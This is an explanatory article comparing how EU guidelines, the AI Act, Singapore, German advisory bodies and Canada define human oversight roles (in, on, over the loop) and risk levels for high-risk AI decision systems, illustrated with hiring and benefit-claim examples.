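# Human oversight and explainability requirements for high-risk AI in ethics guidelines and national advisory reports

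## The documents, and which AI systems they call high-risk

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. Explainability is how well someone can tell people, in terms they can use, how the system works or why it gave a particular output. Since the late 2010s, expert groups, governments and international organisations have asked for both, especially where a system can seriously affect someone's health, safety or basic rights. Typical examples are software that helps decide who receives a welfare benefit, who gets a job interview, or whether a scan shows a tumour.

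Nearly all of these documents refer to the same few roles. If a company develops software that ranks job applications and sells it to a hospital hiring nurses, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The recruiter who reviews the ranking is the overseer, and the nurse who applied is the affected person. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains "provider" and "deployer" as "developers" and "users", but the user in this example is the hospital, not the nurse.

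Under the European Union's AI Act, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include general-purpose AI in the last case. So a hospital that bought a general-purpose chatbot and used it to rank job applicants could become a provider.

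People often call an AI system a "black box" when they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow what happens in between. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives this as a reason for having a law. Often nobody can find out why a system made a decision or prediction, which makes it hard to tell whether it treated someone unfairly, for instance in hiring or in an application for a public benefit. Oversight and explainability both respond to that difficulty. An overseer is supposed to catch bad decisions, and an explanation is supposed to let the overseer or the affected person recognise them.

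### Guidelines, advice and law

The documents that call for human oversight and explainability differ in how binding they are. Ethics guidelines set out principles and requirements that an organisation may adopt or ignore. An advisory opinion goes to a government or parliament, which may legislate based on it or take no action. A law such as the AI Act binds providers and deployers, and public authorities can penalise those who break it.

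The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission set up in 2018, wrote both ethics guidelines for the people who develop, deploy and use AI, and a set of policy and investment recommendations for the EU institutions and member states. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, describes the two as complementary: the guidelines covered how practitioners should behave beyond their legal obligations, and the recommendations covered what rules and policies governments should adopt.

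Several European countries set up their own bodies in 2018. Denmark's business ministry formed an expert group on data ethics in March, and Britain launched a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in November. Germany's parliament and federal government each appointed a commission late in the year. Smuha considers this number of initiatives good for debate but less good for a company that wants to know which rules to follow across the single European market. The Commission wanted one European text for that reason.

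The word "guidelines" can also refer to the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, which interpret a statute and have little to do with ethics. They are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority, but they still matter in practice. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, expects the authorities to start from the Commission's reading, so a company that departs from it should have its reasons on file.

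Technical standards fall between advice and law. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the EU publishes them in its Official Journal. If a provider follows one, the authorities presume that the provider meets the matching legal requirement. Providers don't have to use these standards, but those that don't must show compliance some other way.

### The 2019 European guidelines

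The Commission announced its AI strategy in April 2018 and appointed the expert group in June. It chose 52 members from 28 countries, including academics, lawyers, engineers, companies and civil society organisations. The group's first theoretical input was a statement by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an older advisory body of academics. The Commission wanted more practical guidance on what a developer should do to protect human autonomy, or what a deployer should do to be transparent.

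The group published a draft on 18 December 2018 and received more than 500 comments over six weeks. Some of the comments directly contradicted each other, as did the experts. Smuha, who coordinated the group, recalls that the sharpest split was over whether to discuss artificial general intelligence and artificial moral agents at all. Readers also disagreed about whether the draft was too gloomy or too cheerful about AI. The final text appeared on 8 April 2019, and the Commission welcomed it the same day.

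*Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) requires trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and robust. It includes robustness because a system can do harm even when everyone involved means well. It draws four principles from EU and international human rights law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. From these it derives seven requirements, which the European Commission's page on the guidelines summarises as follows.

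1. Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and there are proper mechanisms for overseeing the system.
2. Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate, reliable and reproducible, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
3. Privacy and data governance: the data are of good quality, and only those with a legitimate claim have access to them.
4. Transparency: people can trace what the system did, know that they are dealing with an AI, and receive explanations suited to them.
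5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to people with disabilities.
6. Societal and environmental well-being: the system benefits everyone, future generations included, and takes the environment into account.
7. Accountability: auditors can examine the algorithms, data and design, and people who suffer harm can obtain redress.

Human oversight is part of the first requirement and explainability part of the fourth. The seventh matters to both because, according to Smuha, it includes trade-offs. The group evidently expected its requirements to conflict sometimes.

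A third chapter turns the requirements into questions that an organisation can ask itself. Companies and others tested these from June to December 2019, and in July 2020 the group issued a revised checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. All of it remained voluntary. Smuha warns that voluntary commitments to ethical principles can become a public relations exercise with nothing behind them. The group responded with the checklist, which makes it harder to sign up without thinking, but organisations that use it still assess themselves.

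### How a system comes to count as high-risk

In 2021 the Commission proposed a binding law. The seven requirements concern AI systems in general, whereas the law imposes heavy duties on only some of them, and so somebody had to draw a line. The AI Act has four levels. It bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring. It attaches strict requirements to high-risk systems, lighter ones to systems of limited risk, and none to the rest. (National advisory bodies have drawn up scales of their own, with different numbers of levels.)

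One way to decide which systems are high-risk is to estimate, case by case, how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. The Commission uses this approach in a method for AI researchers who receive EU funding. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that the researchers rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each fundamental right separately. They assign no numerical scores and do not average across rights, so low ratings for other rights cannot hide a grave threat to one.

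The AI Act mostly works the other way, by listing uses in advance. A system can enter the high-risk class by two routes. The first is for regulated products: the AI is such a product, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The second is a list of uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
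- employment and the management of workers
- essential private and public services, including benefits
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Within each area only the uses that the Act names count as high-risk, and the list is exhaustive until the Commission formally amends it.

The National Law Review notes that medical devices fall under EU product safety law, so diagnostic software is high-risk by the first route if it qualifies as a device and needs an outside assessment. The second route, the list, covers systems that evaluate eligibility for essential public assistance and systems for recruiting or selecting people, including the hospital's ranking software.

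On either route, classification depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider makes the assessment itself, under the supervision of the market surveillance authorities. In its draft, the European Commission tries to stop providers from evading the high-risk classification. Under the draft, a provider cannot avoid it by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them in its advertising. Nor can it split a system into harmless-looking modules, since the European Commission would assess the combination as a whole, including AI agents that act together.

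A list of high-risk uses is easier to apply than an estimate of harm, but it matches actual harm less closely. Two hiring tools fall in the same class even if one is far more accurate. A system that rates the creditworthiness of individuals is high-risk, but one that rates companies is not. In the Commission's reading, this holds even when the system assesses an owner who personally guarantees the company's loan, though the owner might lose as much as any private borrower.

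The Act softens the list with what the Commission calls a filter. A provider may exempt a system for a listed use if the system meets any one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate documents
- it improves the result of something a person has already finished, without changing the substance
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review
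- it performs a preparatory task for an assessment

All four conditions assume that such a system does not materially influence the decision. Meeting one of them is enough, so the provider does not have to show separately that the risk is low. If a system meets none, the provider cannot argue instead that it is harmless. Systems that profile people, meaning those that use personal data to evaluate things such as someone's work performance, health, reliability or behaviour, cannot use the filter at all.

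In the European Commission's view, a tool that shows a benefits official the relevant legal provisions, the rules on jurisdiction and the office's internal guidance could count as preparatory and so be exempt, because it offers general information and does not analyse the claim. If the tool also recommends that the official refuse the claim, it plays a decisive role and loses the exemption. Software that files visa documents into fixed folders may also be exempt, but not if it labels some of them "less useful", because that is already a judgement on the evidence.

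### Whether a human reviewer changes the classification

Under the draft, a provider generally "cannot exempt" its system from the high-risk class simply by requiring human involvement, such as having a person check the output. The European Commission reasons that classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which adding a person does not change. The Act also requires human oversight once a system is high-risk (Article 14), so oversight can hardly be a way of avoiding that class.

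Under the passage on human involvement in the Commission's draft, a high-risk system stays high-risk whether or not a human reviewer can reverse its decisions. The hospital's software therefore stays high-risk even if the recruiter can reject its ranking. The recruiter's powers matter at the next step, in judging whether the hospital and its supplier have met their duties, because the Act calls for overseers who can disregard or override the output. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), an economic model of liability for AI, summarises the draft more narrowly, as holding that a system stays high-risk despite a human reviewer when the reviewer has no real power to reverse its decisions. A reader could wrongly infer from this that a reviewer with that power would take the system out of the high-risk class.

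Human involvement can give a provider some evidence that the system's own task is procedural or preparatory. It also matters to the condition about patterns in past decisions. For example, software might flag that an official's finished eligibility check departs from earlier ones. If the official might then change the result, the exemption depends on a "proper" review. The Commission takes this to mean a meaningful and comprehensive review that weighs the flag together with everything that went into the first assessment. The software therefore has to provide information about the discrepancy as well as the flag.

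### When the European duties begin

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and benefit claims, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and postponed those duties to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028.

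Missing standards were one reason for the delay. Tristan Marcelin's briefing for the European Parliament's research service, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), reports that the Commission asked the European standards bodies in May 2023 for standards on high-risk systems. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and an extended deadline in August. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

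From 2 December 2027, some deployers will have to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template for this assessment until 15 January 2027.

The classification guidelines still appear to be a draft. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026 and later extended the comment deadline from 23 June to 23 July. Secure Privacy reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, but Uuk's newsletter of 24 November, which follows the Act closely, does not mention one. The wording on human reviewers could therefore still change, but a reviewer's presence could take a system out of the high-risk class only if the Commission stopped classifying systems by purpose.

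## Human in the loop, on the loop and in command

The European Commission names three approaches to the human oversight that the 2019 guidelines require: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. The loop is the cycle in which a system takes in data, produces an output and moves on to the next case. The High-Level Expert Group defines each approach by what people are able to do:

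- human in the loop: people can intervene in every decision cycle of the system
- human on the loop: people can intervene during the system's design cycle, and they monitor its operation
- human in command: people can oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide when and how to use it in any particular situation

Being in command includes being able to decide not to use the system. It can also mean deciding how much discretion staff have while they use it, or ensuring that someone can override its decisions. If a hospital uses software to rank applicants for nursing jobs, a recruiter who can change any ranking is in the loop. A personnel manager who helped to set the criteria and checks the monthly figures is on the loop. The directors are in command if they can restrict the software to certain posts or stop using it.

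The group says that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, voluntary guidance that Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission issued in 2020, contains a good example of a case where it is impossible. The ride-hailing company Grab matches drivers to passengers more than 5,000 times a minute. If a person needed ten seconds to check each match, Grab would need over 800 people checking without a pause. Intervention would be undesirable in emergency braking, because a car that waited for permission to brake would be more dangerous.

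The European definition of "in the loop" requires that people be able to intervene in each decision, but not that they do so. A recruiter who can open any ranking but lets most through unread would satisfy it. Many other authors use the phrase only where nothing happens until a person acts.

### Singapore's in, over and out of the loop

In the PDPC's scheme, having a human in the loop means that the AI only recommends, and no decision takes effect without a person's "affirmative actions". The PDPC gives the example of a doctor who uses AI to identify possible diagnoses of an unfamiliar condition but makes the diagnosis personally. The doctor needs enough information to do so, such as which factors the system used and how much weight each one had.

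With a human over the loop, a person monitors the system and can take control when something unexpected happens, such as a failure of the model. The person can also adjust parameters while the system runs. With a human out of the loop, the system has full control and nobody can override it, as when an online shop recommends products automatically. Organisations choose among the three mainly by how probable and how severe the harm would be. (Singapore launched a separate framework for AI agents in January 2026, as the law firm Rahmat Lim's *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes.)

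The European and Singaporean terms overlap less than they seem to. The recruiter who may intervene but need not is in the loop under the European definition and over the loop under Singapore's. The European guidelines have no term for a system that nobody can override. The PDPC has no term for being in command, though it describes people who are in command in the European sense. At the payments company Mastercard, a governance council reviews high-risk AI applications and decides whether the company may implement them.

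The PDPC's examples don't always fit its terms. It illustrates "over the loop" with a satellite navigation system that offers the driver several routes. No route takes effect until the driver picks one, so at that stage the driver is in the loop. The example fits "over the loop" only after the car sets off, when the system follows its plan unless the driver changes something.

The PDPC treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as synonyms, while *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person on the loop, who monitors and handles exceptions, from a person over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. The over-the-loop role is closer to the European "in command". *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) uses "in the loop" for supervision and exception handling, which most recent authors would call "on the loop".

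Some of the confusion over these terms comes from their earlier uses. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "human in the loop" to three fields that give the human different jobs: preventing unintended harm in aviation, authorising consequential actions in autonomous weapons, and supplying feedback for training in machine learning. The terms have long been used in the weapons debate, where Human Rights Watch counted even some weapons with a human on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited.

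If a company promises "a human in the loop" in a policy or sales brochure, readers cannot tell from the phrase whether the system stops when that person is away.

### Necessary or corrective

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose defining a person's role by its causal effect rather than by its position relative to a loop. The test is whether there would still be an output if the person did nothing.

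On their definition, a person is in the loop if the process cannot effectively produce an output without that person's contribution. They call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces outputs by default, but the person can intervene to prevent, modify or override an output, or to change the process itself. This role is corrective, and they compare it to a switch. Both definitions depend on what would happen if the person did not act, so applying them does not require observing a case where the person is absent.

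Engineers had already ranked systems by how much the machine does alone. On an influential scale from 2000, a computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion only if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. The scale presents this as one more step towards automation, but Baum and Laux argue that it is a change in kind, because a person who does nothing blocks the action at level 5 and allows it at level 6.

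The definitions apply to a particular process, and "output" can mean a score, prediction or recommendation as well as a decision. So the same recruiter can have different oversight roles for different outputs. She is not in the loop for the ranking, because the software ranks the nurses without her. If she must sign each rejection letter before it goes out, she is in the loop for the rejections.

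According to Baum and Laux, a person on the loop can act on the machine, the tools used by a person in the loop, that person, the surrounding organisation, and the output before it takes effect. The personnel manager could therefore correct the hospital's process by retraining a recruiter who approves everything. If she stops a particular rejection, the result depends on her just as it would on someone in the loop. But unlike a person in the loop, who is necessary for every output, a person on the loop is necessary only for the outputs they change.

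### During operation, afterwards and in advance

Baum and Laux distinguish three timings for a person on the loop.

In synchronous oversight, a person watches the system during operation and can intervene before an output takes effect. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, concentrates on this stage. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes it as the critical window in which an operator can still prevent harm to the affected person.

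Baum and Laux classify oversight by whether the output has taken effect, not by how many hours have passed. They therefore also count decisions "released only after batch review" as on the loop, which seems to contradict their own definition. If the hospital holds each day's letters until someone has reviewed them, the reviewer is in the loop. The reviewer is on the loop only if the letters also go out on days when nobody reviews them.

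In asynchronous oversight, a person reads logs or carries out audits after the system has operated, and changes how it behaves in future. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) applies this category to a university statistics course. Eight tutors reviewed anonymised conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant, and each week gave feedback on at least five of them. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of this feedback before students encountered changes based on it, so the team used it to update the assistant only once in the three-month study. Although their role was formally corrective, the tutors spent much of the term reviewing conversations with almost no influence on the assistant, and they remained unsure whether their interventions mattered.

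The person sets limits in advance on what the system may do and does not watch it act. Baum and Laux call this kind of oversight anticipatory and expect it to matter most for AI agents that act too fast for anyone to follow. Because every design choice limits a system somehow, they give three conditions that distinguish it from ordinary design: the person acts during the system's operational life, has a specific deployment in mind, and can inspect the results and revise the limits. The last condition is the most important because a limit that nobody can revise is simply part of the design.

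An appeal fits none of these timings neatly. If a bank's system refuses someone a credit card and a clerk later reverses the refusal, the clerk acts after the decision took effect but changes that decision rather than future ones. The most natural solution is to treat the appeal as a new process with the clerk in the loop, though this means that nobody was in or on the loop while the first refusal stood.

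Applied to the same arrangements, the three sets of definitions give different names:

| Arrangement | 2019 European guidelines | PDPC | Baum and Laux |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person must approve each output | in the loop | in the loop | in the loop |
| A person can change each output but need not act | in the loop | over the loop | on the loop, during operation |
| A person reviews results later and adjusts the system | on the loop | out of the loop, in Grab's case | on the loop, after operation |
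| A person sets limits in advance and can revise them | on the loop | over the loop, if the person can adjust them during operation | on the loop, in advance |
| Directors decide whether to introduce the system | in command | no term | outside the taxonomy |
| Nobody can correct the system at any stage | no term | out of the loop | no term |

Grab describes its system as having a human out of the loop, although it continuously reviews the model. If those reviews can change how the model allocates trips, Grab has people on the loop in Baum and Laux's sense. Both descriptions are then accurate, because Grab's refers to the allocation of a single trip and Baum and Laux's term covers the process that allocates all trips.

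"In command" also covers two kinds of decision. Baum and Laux consider only systems in operation, so a decision to buy the hospital's software falls outside their scheme. A director who can suspend the software once it is running can change the process itself, and is therefore on the loop.

### Whether the person judges independently

Baum and Laux treat how a person reaches a judgement as a separate dimension from that person's place in the causal chain. They call a judgement complementary if the person could in principle have formed it by independent means, with the machine only adding information. They call it hybrid if it could not have had the same content without the machine's way of representing the situation. They accept that the distinction is a matter of degree.

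Either kind of judgement can occur in either position:

- In the loop, complementary: a judge sees a score for the risk of reoffending, weighs it against the law and the facts, and decides on parole.
- In the loop, hybrid: a surgeon operates through an augmented-reality display, in which the system marks tissue boundaries that the surgeon could not otherwise see.
- On the loop, complementary: an operator watches a fleet of warehouse robots on camera and steps in when her own knowledge of the warehouse suggests it.
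- On the loop, hybrid: a doctor supervises a system that warns of deteriorating patients in intensive care, and after long use has come to see danger as the system does.

The intensive-care doctor is the most troubling of the four cases. He has enough control over the system, since he can override its priorities and change its alarm thresholds. But an overseer must also be able to assess the system at least partly independently, and his sense of what a dangerous patient looks like now comes from the system. Even when he overrides it, he uses concepts he learned from it. The same could happen to the recruiter after two years of seeing the software's rankings. She might sincerely agree with them because she has absorbed the software's criteria for a promising nurse.

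This distinction is harder to apply than the causal one. Someone can check how the software works to see whether letters go out without the recruiter's signature, but that won't show whether she would have formed the same judgement without the software. Baum and Laux leave the measurement to empirical research. Their example of the judge is also more optimistic than some of the evidence they cite. Green and Chen found in 2019 that risk scores can change decisions, sometimes for the worse, even when a person formally makes them.

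### Four hard cases

Suppose a recruiter must click "approve" before any rejection letter goes out, and she always clicks. Under Baum and Laux's definition, she is in the loop because no letter can go out without her click, even if she has never withheld it. But they do not count this as oversight. Faas and colleagues, who include Baum, say more bluntly that an approval step people complete as a matter of routine provides no oversight at all.

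The EDPS goes further and recommends that deployers presume a process is automated when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. Its example is a tool that Durham's police force in England introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but frequently followed the rating. They can still be described as in the loop, because Baum and Laux consider whether the process could run without the officers' involvement, while the EDPS considers what that involvement contributes.

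The difference between a human in the loop and one on the loop matters in European law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Baum and Laux think this most naturally requires a human in the loop. A routine click of approval might seem to satisfy that wording. But Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system, and a routine click is not effective oversight. A well-prepared person on the loop may therefore protect applicants better than an inattentive person in the loop.

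Baum and Laux then conclude, more debatably, that oversight always means being on the loop, so someone in the loop is never an overseer in that capacity. This contradicts the 2019 guidelines, which list "in the loop" as a form of oversight, and the PDPC, which describes it as the active and involved form. It also fits badly with the case of a recruiter who must sign every letter, reads each application carefully and refuses to sign the bad ones, since she is plainly checking the system. Baum and Laux can reply that she holds two roles, as part of the process and as its overseer, and they do allow one person to hold both. But this reply relies on their premise that oversight comes from outside the process. Without that premise, she would still meet their definition of an overseer as someone prepared and positioned to monitor the system and intervene so as to substantially reduce its risks.

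A recruiter is on the loop if the system sends each letter after ten seconds unless she presses "stop". She may see the same screen and ranking as when she had to click to send a letter, and she can still intervene while the system is running, but the letters now go out even if she leaves her desk. Ten seconds is hardly enough time to read an application, but she would still be on the loop if she had ten days.

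To be on the loop in real time, a person needs enough time to intervene. Baum and Laux don't regard the driver as being on the loop in real time when a car brakes by itself in an emergency, because the braking happens too fast for anyone to correct it. A person can still be on the loop in advance by adjusting the brakes' sensitivity or the distance at which they engage, perhaps within a range fixed by law. If nobody can revisit those settings, nobody is in or on the loop for the braking. In the same car, a driver who must confirm each lane change is in the loop for lane changes, and one who can override the choice of route is on the loop for the route.

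The braking case shows that the causal definition still depends partly on human ability. A person is on the loop only if they could intervene to change the output, and whether they could depends on reaction times. Whether the ten-second window is long enough is debatable. A trained recruiter might spot an obvious error in that time, such as a missing qualification, but not an unfair comparison between two long careers.

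Finally, suppose a manager watches the software all day, sees that every output is sound, and rightly does nothing. The outputs would have been the same without her. Baum and Laux accept this but deny that she was idle. They argue that she would have stopped a defective output, and that she vouched for the outputs she let pass. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise include doing nothing among the decisions an overseer can reach after assessing the risk.

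A manager who slept through the day would leave the same record of interventions as an attentive manager who did not intervene. Both would also have held the same position, with the same stop button in reach. To tell them apart, the hospital would have to find out how each would have responded to a bad output, for example by planting one.

### What the causal definition leaves open

The definition does determine what happens when the person is absent. If the recruiter falls ill, the letters either wait for her or go out unchecked, and the hospital can find out which without judging how good she is at her job. It then knows whether to look for approvals given out of habit or for cases where someone should have stepped in but nobody noticed.

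The term "human in the loop" does not specify where a process begins and ends. A provider could count the ranking of applicants and the rejection letter as one process and describe a recruiter as in the loop. If the provider counted them separately, nobody would be in the loop for the ranking. Both descriptions can be true, so a reader needs to know which output the provider means.

It also doesn't remove the difficulty of making one person both user and overseer. Someone who has to keep a process moving may lack the distance to question it, but a small department may have no one else available. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent overseer elsewhere in the organisation, or designing the system to show where the person's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. Gaube and colleagues offer a division of labour for the first option. In a hospital's radiology department, a radiologist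 corrects the AI's report on one patient, a system designer watches for declining performance across many patients, and a compliance officer can insist on retraining. The radiologist may be both user and overseer, but the other two don't depend on the AI to finish the day's scans.

Above all, the definition does not require the person to be good at the task. A recruiter who has learned to recognise bad rankings and one who has never seen the software before can hold the same oversight position. Baum and Laux therefore include preparation and the ability to intervene in their separate definition of an overseer. They also admit that the definition's key word, "substantially", is hard to apply. No agreed measure exists of how much risk an overseer must remove before a system is safe enough.

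## How much human involvement national bodies require at each level of risk

National bodies estimate how much harm a decision could do and ask for more human involvement, or stricter controls of other kinds, as the possible harm grows. They have mostly avoided measuring how much risk an overseer removes. A checklist from the EDPS (2026) likewise calls for more formal, robust and fail-safe oversight where data processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter arrangements elsewhere. Most of the disagreement is about who estimates the harm and what people then have to do.

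Two German advisory bodies, the Canadian government and Singapore's PDPC have each set out how much human involvement is needed at each level of risk. An invented case makes their approaches easier to compare. Suppose a public office pays a rent supplement to people on low incomes. Software checks each application against tax and residence records and estimates whether the applicant qualifies. Part of this is arithmetic, but some takes judgement, such as deciding whether two people at one address share a household. One applicant is a cleaner whose hours change every week. If the office wrongly refuses her, she will fall behind with her rent and may lose her flat.

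The office could use the software in three ways:

- preparation: the software gathers the records, and an official decides
- recommendation: the software recommends approval or refusal, and an official decides
- full automation: the software approves or refuses by itself, and the cleaner can appeal

### The German Data Ethics Commission's five levels

The German government gave its Data Ethics Commission, a group of 16 people from law, ethics, computer science, business and consumer protection, one year to propose rules for data and algorithms. Its opinion of October 2019 covers algorithmic systems in general, because the commission saw AI as only one variety of them. It distinguishes three kinds of decision by how the work is divided between person and machine:

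- algorithm-based: a person decides, relying wholly or partly on information that an algorithm produced
- algorithm-driven: a person decides, but the system's output shapes the decision so strongly that it restricts the person's actual ability to decide
- algorithm-determined: the consequence follows automatically, with no human decision in the individual case

A decision is algorithm-based when a system helps prepare it and algorithm-determined when the system fully automates it. When a system recommends a decision, the result could be algorithm-based or algorithm-driven. If the official has the cleaner's records, half an hour and no reason to fear disagreeing, her decision is algorithm-based. If she has four minutes and must write a memo each time she disagrees with the recommendation, it is probably algorithm-driven, although her legal powers are the same. The commission wanted additional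 safeguards for both algorithm-based and algorithm-driven decisions, since in practice the systems involved can influence an outcome almost as much as a fully automatic one.

The strictness of the rules depends on a system's "criticality", which combines how likely harm is with how severe it would be. Severity includes the importance of the rights affected, the number of people affected and the harm to society as a whole. Likelihood depends partly on how complex the decision is, whether its effects can be reversed, and what role the algorithm plays in it. The commission proposed five levels:

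1. Zero or negligible potential for harm: nothing beyond the quality rules that apply to any product.
2. Some potential for harm: measures such as a published risk assessment, disclosure to supervisory bodies and checks after the event.
3. Regular or significant potential for harm: in addition, possibly a licence before use.
4. Serious potential for harm: closer oversight and more transparency, which can extend to publishing the factors in the calculation and their weights, or to a live interface through which a regulator watches the system continuously.
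5. Untenable potential for harm: a complete or partial ban.

None of the levels requires a human decision-maker. Regulators become more involved as the levels rise, and may license the system at Level 3 and monitor it constantly at Level 4. The official's role matters earlier, when someone estimates the likelihood of harm, so a system that only informs an official could end up on a lower level than one that decides alone. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, by contrast, adding a reviewer generally does not change a system's class. The German approach would be easy to abuse if any reviewer counted, but the category of algorithm-driven decisions makes abuse harder because it depends on how much freedom the official really has to decide.

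For the rent supplement, the commission's separate advice on public authorities matters more than the risk levels. The commission considered state use of algorithms particularly sensitive and wanted at least a comprehensive risk assessment. It wanted to limit algorithms to peripheral tasks in law-making and the courts. But it saw "enormous potential" in administration, especially in services and benefits, and urged the legislator to permit more partly and fully automated procedures there. It considered the existing provision in Germany's Administrative Procedures Act too restrictive and wanted to replace the general prohibition in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation with a more flexible, risk-based rule.

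So the office could let the software refuse the cleaner without an official's involvement if it protects her in other ways. The office would have to give her reasons specific to her case, as German authorities generally must. The commission accepts that this may rule out software too complex to provide such reasons. Where software enforces rules automatically, the commission also wants a person to be able to override it in a specific case.

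The office could not easily tell which level applied. Losing a flat sounds serious enough for Level 4, while the ordinary refusal of a small supplement might be Level 3. The commission published no scoring method and left the legislator to develop the criteria.

### Canada's four impact levels

Canada has a scoring method, set out in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive took effect in April 2019 and binds federal departments, although it is an administrative instrument, not a statute. It covers any system that makes an administrative decision about a client or helps an official make one.

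According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers systems even where an officer makes the final decision. Its examples include systems that review benefit applications and recommend approval or denial, and systems that summarise a client's information for an officer who determines eligibility. The rent software would therefore be covered even if it only prepared the file. Software that applies an age limit fixed in a regulation is not covered because it replaces no judgement. The guide also lists institutions to which the directive does not apply, including the Canada Revenue Agency, which has its own governing law.

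A department has to complete a questionnaire before it puts a system into use, and publish the results. It does so for real benefit systems: *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* concerns automation that supports decisions on disability benefits. The answers place the system on one of four levels, and the level determines what the department must do. In the directive's April 2023 version, the main requirements were as follows:

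| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical effects | brief and reversible | short-term, probably reversible | ongoing, hard to reverse | perpetual and irreversible |
| Human involvement | the system may decide without direct human involvement | as Level I | people intervene at specified points, and a person makes the final decision | as Level III |
| Staff training | none | documentation | documentation and courses | documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion |
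| Approval | none | none | deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

Canada requires more human involvement in two ways as the level of risk rises. From Level III upwards, an official must be in the loop for each decision. The power to approve the system also passes to the department's most senior official and then, at a higher level, to a committee of ministers. In the terms of the 2019 European guidelines, Canada puts someone more powerful in command of riskier systems.

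The department must also explain more to the client as the level rises. At the lowest level it only has to publish a general explanation of common results. At higher levels it must give the client a plain-language explanation with any decision that denies a benefit or service. The cleaner would get one with her refusal and would learn how to challenge the decision.

According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the government last amended the directive on 24 June 2025, mainly to increase transparency, strengthen senior officials' accountability, and improve testing and monitoring. Existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a framework for adapting American guidance on AI risk to Canadian rules. The amendment appears to have kept the division between the lower and upper levels. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal analysis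 from November, still describes a final decision by a human as compulsory at the two highest levels, though it cites the 2023 text.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the amendment, would still let a system at Level I or II decide alone, but people would take part in quality assurance and could override it. At the higher levels, people would have to review the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness; merely signing them would no longer be enough. Departments would record complaints and human overrides and use them to find faults. From Level II up, clients who were refused would learn the main factors behind the output and how officers had used it. The adopted directive is numbered differently from this draft, so individual requirements may have changed too.

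In Baum and Laux's terms, the draft places people on the loop at the two lower risk levels and requires more of the person in the loop at the two higher levels.

#### How a system gets its level

The department's risk score determines whether an official must decide the cleaner's claim. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026 version) has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points, it deducts 15 per cent from its risk score. A final score of up to 25 per cent of the maximum means Level I, up to 50 per cent Level II, up to 75 per cent Level III, and anything higher Level IV.

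Suppose the rent software scores 12 points for the project, 9 for the system, 8 for the algorithm, 6 for the type of decision, 32 for its impact and 28 for its data. The total is 95 points, or 56 per cent of 169, which puts it at Level III, where an official has to make every final decision. Now suppose the office has consulted widely, documented its data, kept audit trails and set up a good appeals process, and so earns 62 of the 77 mitigation points, just over 80 per cent. The risk score then falls to 80.75, or 48 per cent, and the system drops to Level II, where it may refuse the same cleaner by itself.

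This may be a sensible reward for careful work, but a small difference on the form can have a large effect. With 61 mitigation points, the office would have stayed at Level III. The directive has no intermediate step, so it would require the official for every claim or for none.

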